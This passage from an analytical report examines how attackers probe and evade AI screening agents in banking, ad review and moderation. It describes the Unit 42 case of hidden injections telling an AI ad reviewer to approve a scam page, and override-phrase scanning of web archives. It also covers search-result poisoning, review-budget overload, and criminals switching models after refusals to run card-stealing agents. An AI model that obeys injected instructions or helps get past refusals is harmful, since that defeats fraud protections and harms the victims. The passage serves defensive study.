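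Looking things up protects the screener only if the attacker cannot influence what it finds, so search results are weak evidence. Chernakov and colleagues' agent scores each of ten web pages and averages the scores for each question. If two pages describe a fraud conviction and score 0.9, and the other eight are harmless and score zero, the average is 0.18. If an attacker pushed one of the two out of the top ten and a harmless page took its place, the average would fall to 0.09. The agent receives each page's score before it gives a verdict, so it might still notice the conviction.

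*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) studies a more deliberate version, in which an attacker mixes forged documents with genuine search results, records which forgeries mislead a search agent, and uses the successes and failures to design new ones. The attacker then probes the agent through its sources instead of through the item under review.

Court records, company registers and a bank's own ledgers are harder to alter. For the café with six cash deposits of about $9,000, an agent could compare the cash with the café's card sales and its payments to suppliers. A launderer could invent a busy month, but would have to buy enough coffee and milk to match it. Such checks should make evasion more expensive, though none of these studies measured by how much.

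An agent can also connect attempts that look harmless one at a time. *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea from payment fraud detection to simulated attacks on AI agents. Its detector tracked retries, refused actions and growing risk over a whole session, and caught 66% of attacks, compared with 15% for a detector that looked at single inputs. It also took 4.6 milliseconds per check instead of 43, because it was a small conventional model. The attacks followed a few set patterns and had a different purpose from fraud, so the result is only an analogy, but it suggests that a screener can get much of the benefit of memory without a large language model.

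### Asking the customer

An agent can ask a suspicious customer something only the real account holder should know. Chan and Chan had a language model write questions from a customer's records, such as which train station the person had used most recently, and then judge the answers by meaning. In a test with prepared answers, the system accepted 99.5% of correct answers that were worded slightly differently and 0.1% of wrong ones.

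An impostor's chance of getting in may be higher than 0.1%, because an impostor may know some of the answers. Suppose a thief with access to the victim's phone can answer 60% of the questions. The thief would get five out of five right 8% of the time. If the system allowed three attempts with new questions each time, the thief's chance of getting in would rise to 22%. Changing the questions makes it harder to reuse an old answer, but it also gives the thief another chance to get easy questions.

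The customer also learns something from every question. A bank that asks for a supplier's invoice reveals that it doubts where the money came from, and a launderer can prepare the invoice before the next attempt. The bank learns more if it asks several customers different questions than if it always asks for the same document.

Long conversations may also favor a persuasive fraudster. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social platform on which AI fraudsters tried to talk AI users into sending money. For one fraudster model, the success rate rose from 11% after five rounds to 60% after 40. The targets were playing ordinary users, not screeners, and a stronger model in that role was much harder to fool. The result is still a reason to limit how long a customer can argue with an agent that can approve payments.

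### Tests in which the attacker adapts

Ren and colleagues also tested an AI screener on the same platform, which had 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters. A language model read everyone's public posts and comments, gave each account a risk score and banned those above a threshold. In the basic test, the screener caught about 75% of one group of fraudsters without banning any ordinary users. The share of users who lost money fell from 15% to 3%.

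The researchers then let the fraudsters learn from the bans. In each of five rounds, the platform removed 20% of the fraudsters, and the rest saw what the banned accounts had posted in public. The share of fraudsters the screener detected (its recall) fell from about 90% to 75%, though it still banned no honest users.

This is direct evidence that an AI screener can become less effective as attackers adapt, but the size of the drop is uncertain. There were only ten fraudsters at the start, so the later rounds tested the screener on a handful of accounts. If the platform removed the most obvious fraudsters first, recall would have fallen even if the others had learned nothing. Recall was already about 75% in the basic test, where fraudsters did not adapt. The screener wrongly banned none of the 100 honest users, but a sample that small is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 30,000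 people on a platform with a million users.

*Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a design that would help show whether attackers are learning or just persisting. In it, some attackers send one message, others follow a fixed script over several rounds, and others rewrite each message in response to the screener's last action. If the rewritten messages do no better than the script, the attacker has gained nothing from the feedback.

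The detectors in those tests stayed the same while the attackers changed. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) compared ways to prepare a detector of coordinated influence campaigns. After training each detector, the researchers froze it and gave new attackers 100 rounds of practice against it. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed when facing the most successful type of attacker.

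| How the researchers trained the detector | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| On attackers that did not change | 81% |
| Against one type of adapting attacker | 64% |
| Against a varied group of attackers, in random order | 37% |
| Against a varied group, with the full training method | 23% |

The detector in the second row missed only 31% of attacks by the type of attacker it had trained against, but that training prepared it poorly for other types. A firm that tests its agent only against its own staff's favorite tricks may have the same problem. However, the attackers were simulated, and real ones would lose accounts during 100 rounds of practice.

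Continuing to update the screener appears to help too. *Pretext* (2026) tested attacks on AI systems that detect malicious add-ons for AI agents, and attackers needed more tries when the detector also learned. *CoDeL* (2026) found a larger difference with prompt injection. The attacker's success rate rose from 27% to 66% against a fixed agent, but fell from 29% to 3% when both the attacker and the agent learned.

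The update can be as simple as a written summary. In *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025), a language model summarised the tricks used in each round of simulated phishing and gave the summary to the simulated victim before the next round. Within the first few rounds, the victim became much less likely to visit the phishing page. A bank could add such a summary to an agent's instructions the same day, without retraining the model. But the victim's notes became more general over time, and a screener that treated every urgent message as suspicious would also block legitimate ones.

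### What each side pays

Agents cost more to run than fixed classifiers. Chernakov and colleagues did not publish a price per customer, but in their design, three questions about each of ten pages and a final verdict take 31 calls to the language model. At a hypothetical tenth of a cent per call, one review costs about 3 cents.

The bank in the opening example would pay $31,000 a day to review all one million payments this way, but only $313 to review the 10,100 or so that it stops. This is one reason to put a cheap classifier in front of an agent. Another is speed, since a shop can't wait for 31 calls to a language model before it accepts a card.

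Attackers can also target a limited review budget. Suppose a platform has 10,000 suspicious posts a day and can pay for 12,000 reviews. If a spammer adds 5,000 more suspicious posts, 3,000 of the 15,000, or a fifth, go unreviewed. The platform must either let those posts through or block them all, including the honest ones. If each account costs 8 cents and produces seven flagged posts, the attack would cost the spammer about $57.

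The platform could review the other 3,000 posts for about $93, so an attack on the computing budget alone might not achieve much. Analysts' time is harder to increase. If an analyst had to spend five minutes approving each of the agent's recommendations, the 5,000 extra posts would take more than 400 hours. So the human approval step, which protects customers from the agent's mistakes, is also the easiest part of the system to overload.

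A sender could also try to use up the agent's budget for a single case by supplying hundreds of pages of documents. The computer-security agent described earlier must decide from the evidence it has when its budget runs out. A bank could respond by refusing to approve any case the agent hasn't finished, but this could also block honest businesses with complicated records. These attacks on review budgets are inferred from how the systems work, not from experiments.

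Reviews should become cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the daily cost of reviewing all of the bank's payments would fall from $31,000 to about $2,400 in a year. The bank's actual bill might fall less, because firms often switch to newer, more expensive models.

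The same fall in prices lets attackers rehearse more often on a private copy and rewrite a message more times before sending it. But the price of a phone number or a stolen card doesn't depend on the price of AI. Suppose a spammer pays 1 cent for the AI that writes each message, and each flag uses up 1.1 cents' worth of an account. A 13-fold fall in AI prices would cut the cost of a flagged probe only from 2.1 cents to about 1.2 cents. The account would then make up more than 90% of that cost, so the platform could raise the spammer's costs most by making accounts harder to replace.

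## Recorded attempts to deceive AI screeners, and attackers who use AI

An AI screening agent reads the item it is judging, so a scammer can try to give it orders. In this tactic, called prompt injection, the scammer puts text in an advertisement, document or web page in the hope that a language model will take it as an instruction. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes what the team believes is the first known attempt to trick an AI ad reviewer this way.

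### A scam page addressed to an AI reviewer

The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and made-up customer comments. Text in its code, invisible to human visitors, told an AI reviewer that a compliance team had already checked the advertisement and that the reviewer should approve it. Unit 42 counted 24 injections on one page, with much the same message hidden in different ways from people and from simpler security software.

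The attempt may not have worked. Unit 42 calls it a "bypass" in its heading, but the researchers knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had beaten an advertisement reviewer in real use. It isn't clear that an AI reviewer ever read the page.

A scammer who puts many injections on one page doesn't need feedback, because they can try everything at once instead of revising one version after each result. If each injection had an independent 5% chance of working (an invented figure), there would be a 71% chance that at least one of 24 worked, and the scammer would risk one rejected page instead of up to 24.

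The chances are probably not independent, though, because a reviewer that never takes instructions from the page it is checking would ignore all 24 injections. Extra injections also give the platform more to find. If a scan for hidden text had a 5% chance of detecting each one, it would have the same 71% chance of catching the page.

The scammer would also learn little from an approval. Any of the injections could have caused it, or the reviewer might have passed the page without them. To find out whether the hidden text mattered, the scammer would have to submit the same page without it.

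Whoever wrote the page labelled the injections in its code, starting with "Layer 1". These labels would help someone testing the methods one at a time, but they could equally come from a checklist. As with the blurry logos on phishing pages, the finished page doesn't show whether there were earlier versions or what happened to them.

### Searching the web for prompt injections

Google looked for prompt injections on a much larger scale, using Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. The search had three steps:

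1. Find pages containing common phrases, such as those that tell an AI to ignore its instructions.
2. Have Gemini, Google's language model, judge what each passage was for and whether it belonged with the rest of the page.
3. Check the results by hand.

The second step was necessary because most of the matching pages in early trials were articles about prompt injection. Unit 42's own article contains examples of such prompts and opens with a notice to AI agents not to follow them. A screener that rejected every page with suspicious wording would reject a lot of security research.

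Many of the injections Google found were harmless. Some were pranks, and some asked AI assistants to add useful context to their summaries. Others tried to keep AI systems off a website or to make them recommend a particular business. A small number tried to steal data, and several tried to delete the reader's files, but these mostly looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners.

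None of the categories Google described involved getting a bad item past a screener. The closest was the text promoting a business, because similar text could influence a screening agent that reads search results, like the one Chernakov and colleagues built to check bank customers.

Google found 32% more malicious injections in the archive for February 2026 than in the one for November 2025, but didn't publish either count. The increase could easily be due to chance if the counts were as small as 25 and 33.

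The search could also miss pages like the military glasses advertisement, because Google searched mostly static pages for familiar phrases. That advertisement disguised some of its hidden text and assembled some of it only after the page loaded. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, where a scammer might expect AI moderation.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with a search by the security company Forcepoint. Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites, which suggests that their owners were sharing tools. One widely copied passage looked like a test of which AI systems would obey, possibly to prepare for a more harmful attack.

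That passage is the closest thing to probing in either search. But a test is useful only if its author can see the result, for instance because an AI that obeys opens a page on the author's website. Google found one injection that sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. The aim seemed to be to waste their time, but the site's owner could also have used visitor records to see which systems had followed the instruction. Both examples addressed any AI that read the page, not screeners specifically.

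### Job applications, research papers and malware

Unit 42 also mentions earlier reports of job applicants who hid "hire me" instructions in their CVs and researchers who hid requests for favourable reviews in their papers. It describes these cases as low-impact or anecdotal. The cases show that people outside organised crime have tried to influence AI screeners, but they aren't evidence of repeated probing.

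A job applicant would find it hard to tell from the results whether hidden text works. Suppose 4% of applications normally lead to an interview and the hidden text doubles that to 8% (both figures are invented). The applicant would have to send about 550 applications with the text and 550 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most applicants who hide text have therefore probably never tested the trick on an employer's system, though they may have tried it on a public chatbot.

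Researchers get more feedback because they receive written reviews. An unusually enthusiastic review might mean that the trick worked or that the reviewer liked the paper, and a researcher who submits only a few papers a year couldn't easily tell which.

Malware can also contain material meant to mislead anyone who examines it. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described two malicious programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that hackers linked to Russia had used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained harmless decoy code that a language model had probably written. LONGSTREAM's decoy code included 32 checks of the computer's daylight-saving setting, which made the program look more like a routine administrative tool.

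The decoys probably weren't designed for AI analysts. CANFAIL still contained the language model's comments identifying certain blocks of code that did nothing. These comments would have helped an AI analyst understand the program. They also suggest that nobody had tested the file against such an analyst, or even read it closely.

### What attackers ask an AI for

Attackers can also use AI to produce and test variants of their material. In its August 2026 report, Meta analysed about a month of requests to its assistant, Meta AI, that a classifier had flagged as possible cyber misuse. Nearly 92% involved exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Only 1% involved evasion, meaning ways to get past antivirus software, avoid analysis or disguise malicious code. Meta concluded that most of these users were still building their tools and few were preparing to release them.

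The 1% figure has several other possible explanations. Someone with working malware can pay a crypting service as little as $15 to disguise it instead of asking a chatbot. The figure also counts prompts, not people, and Meta didn't say how many prompts it flagged in total. A scammer who asks for ten politer versions of an advertisement, hoping one will pass moderation, might not trigger a cyber classifier. Meta warns that its findings depend on where and how it looks.

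Meta saw some users revise their work repeatedly. One kept asking for changes to a fake Meta security alert, such as removing the emojis and adding details about the victim's device and location. The changes seem meant to convince victims rather than to get past a filter, and Meta doesn't say the user was responding to blocked messages.

According to Meta, AI had not automated fraud from end to end. Scammers used it to create profiles, pictures and messages in many languages, but still had trouble setting up businesses that could take payments, moving the money and laundering it. They also found it hard to create accounts in bulk because established platforms are good at recognising automation, although whoever built up the 575,000 dormant accounts in the same report had made considerable progress.

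Meta also said it had not yet seen attackers use AI agents extensively at scale. Its report mainly covers the first half of 2026, and other companies have since described attackers who rely heavily on agents.

### Malware that changes without learning

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers trying to use AI for evasion had begun to use malware that alters its behaviour while it runs. The May 2026 edition gave two examples. PROMPTFLUX uses Gemini to generate code for modifying itself. HONESTCUE prompts Gemini for ways to disguise its code from antivirus products that look for known patterns. The group says such work is often experimental.

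A program that rewrites itself is not necessarily probing, because it may never find out which versions an antivirus product detected. Suppose, for illustration, that a product detects half of all rewritten copies. If every victim receives a different, untested copy, the attacker immediately loses half the copies. An attacker who tests ten versions on a private scanner and releases one that passes loses none at first. AI makes the ten versions easier to write, but the attacker still needs the scanner to find out which ones pass.

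The group also saw attackers using AI agents alongside practice systems with deliberate security flaws, which suggests they wanted to refine their exploits before using them. This resembles malware authors' private testing, but the aim was to make the exploits reliable. The report doesn't say that the practice systems included a detector.

Some attackers also register accounts with AI companies automatically, to get cheap access to AI through free trials and to get around usage limits. AI companies, like social platforms, thus have a problem with attackers who can replace their accounts cheaply.

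### Agents that stole payment cards

The clearest evidence of criminals using agents comes from two card thefts in the second half of 2026. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) described a campaign that the security firm Gambit reconstructed from a criminal's server. The operator used three open-source AI programs. Strix looked for security holes in websites, Cairn exploited them, and Hermes coordinated the work.

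Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attacks and got into at least 27 companies to varying degrees. Over the whole campaign, the thefts included at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies. According to the operator's own accounts, 101 completed website scans cost an average of $25.46 each, whether or not the operator then stole anything.

*One Operator, 1,951 Prompts, 600,000 Card Records* (Whitehead, 2026) presented the case in October as "what one person did in five days". Sela's report ties only the 105 attacks and 27 companies to those five days. The campaign began in July, and the operator typed the 1,951 prompts over 260 sessions.

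In a second case, another security company, SOCRadar, found an attacker's server open to the internet, with 737,793 card numbers from three payment processors. SOCRadar published its report, *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026), on 30 November. The case was in the news in December, for example in Tom's Guide's *Hackers spent just $200 using AI*.

An operator ran Strix against 26 payment and affiliate companies in nine days, at about $3 per company, according to *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026), ThreatRoundup's summary of SOCRadar's findings. SOCRadar has only medium confidence that agents running on Cairn then extracted the cards.

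In both cases the agents were looking for ways into computer systems, and neither report describes them testing a fraud model. Sela says that Cairn chose each line of attack through extensive probing, so criminals already have software that can try something, read the response and decide what to try next. This method may work less well on a payment screener, which may return only a generic decline where a badly secured website might return detailed error messages. A thief may also lose the card after a failed payment, whereas a failed attempt on a website usually has no consequences for the attacker.

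An attacker who has stolen many cards could bear that loss more easily. SOCRadar's operator had 184,965 cards with security codes. Losing a card on every one of the 4,000 attempts in Lunghi and colleagues' simulation would have used up about 2% of them. Some of the cards had probably expired. The operator probably planned to sell the cards, because the data was arranged in a format used by shops that sell stolen cards.

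ThreatRoundup reports that the operator's traffic also passed through a pool of 3,537 proxies, which could make many attempts look unrelated. If every proxy had a different internet address, the operator could have made 17,685 guesses a day even under the strictest per-address limit in Ali and colleagues' study, five guesses a day.

Meta's figures could not have included this activity, because neither operator is reported to have used a Meta model. Sela's operator used Chinese models and an older Anthropic model, turning to the latter after newer ones refused. SOCRadar's operator used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and switched for the last four runs to a version that supposedly refused fewer requests. If an AI company blocks an attacker, the attack may therefore continue where the company can't see it.

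By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group had written in a new edition of its report that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous systems made up of several agents. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reported that one such system had exploited known software flaws without human input. This evidence is more recent than Meta's, but it also concerns breaking into computers.

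### What the case reports leave out

Investigators discovered both card thefts because they got access to the attacker's server. Operators who protect their servers better are less likely to appear in such reports. If investigators could find one operator in two this way, a rough estimate from two known cases would be four operators in total, but if they could find only one in 50, it would be 100. Nobody knows the true rate, so these cases aren't enough to tell how common such attacks are.

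Both operators used Strix and Cairn, so the two reports might describe the same people, but this is weak evidence because anyone can download these programs.

Even a recovered server gives an incomplete record. Of the 105 attacks launched in September, the records of 57 had been deleted before Gambit could study them. Gambit also relied partly on the agents' accounts of what they had done, which can be wrong. It checked many of these claims against stolen data and live websites and found them accurate, but could not check them all.

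Some apparent attacks turn out to be research. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, the AI-powered ransomware program PromptLock was a demonstration by researchers at New York University. The security firm ESET at first mistook it for an active threat. Most companies that publish these reports also sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have more reason to publicise new threats than searches that found nothing.

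AI agents could eventually provide better evidence of probing than human attackers. A phisher who changes a logo after being blocked usually leaves no record of why, but an agent's logs may record what it tried, how the screener responded and what it did next. If investigators recovered the logs of an agent that had tested payments or advertisements, they could see directly whether it had learned from the screener's decisions.

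Successful prompt injections are harder to find, because an advertisement that deceived an AI reviewer looks like any other approved advertisement. A platform could search a random sample of approved advertisements for hidden text, then run the reviewer several times on each advertisement where it found some, both with and without the text. If the reviewer approved the version with hidden text much more often, the injection had probably worked. If a sample of 10,000 contained no hidden text, probably fewer than 3 in 10,000 approved advertisements contain any, assuming that the search could recognise all of it.
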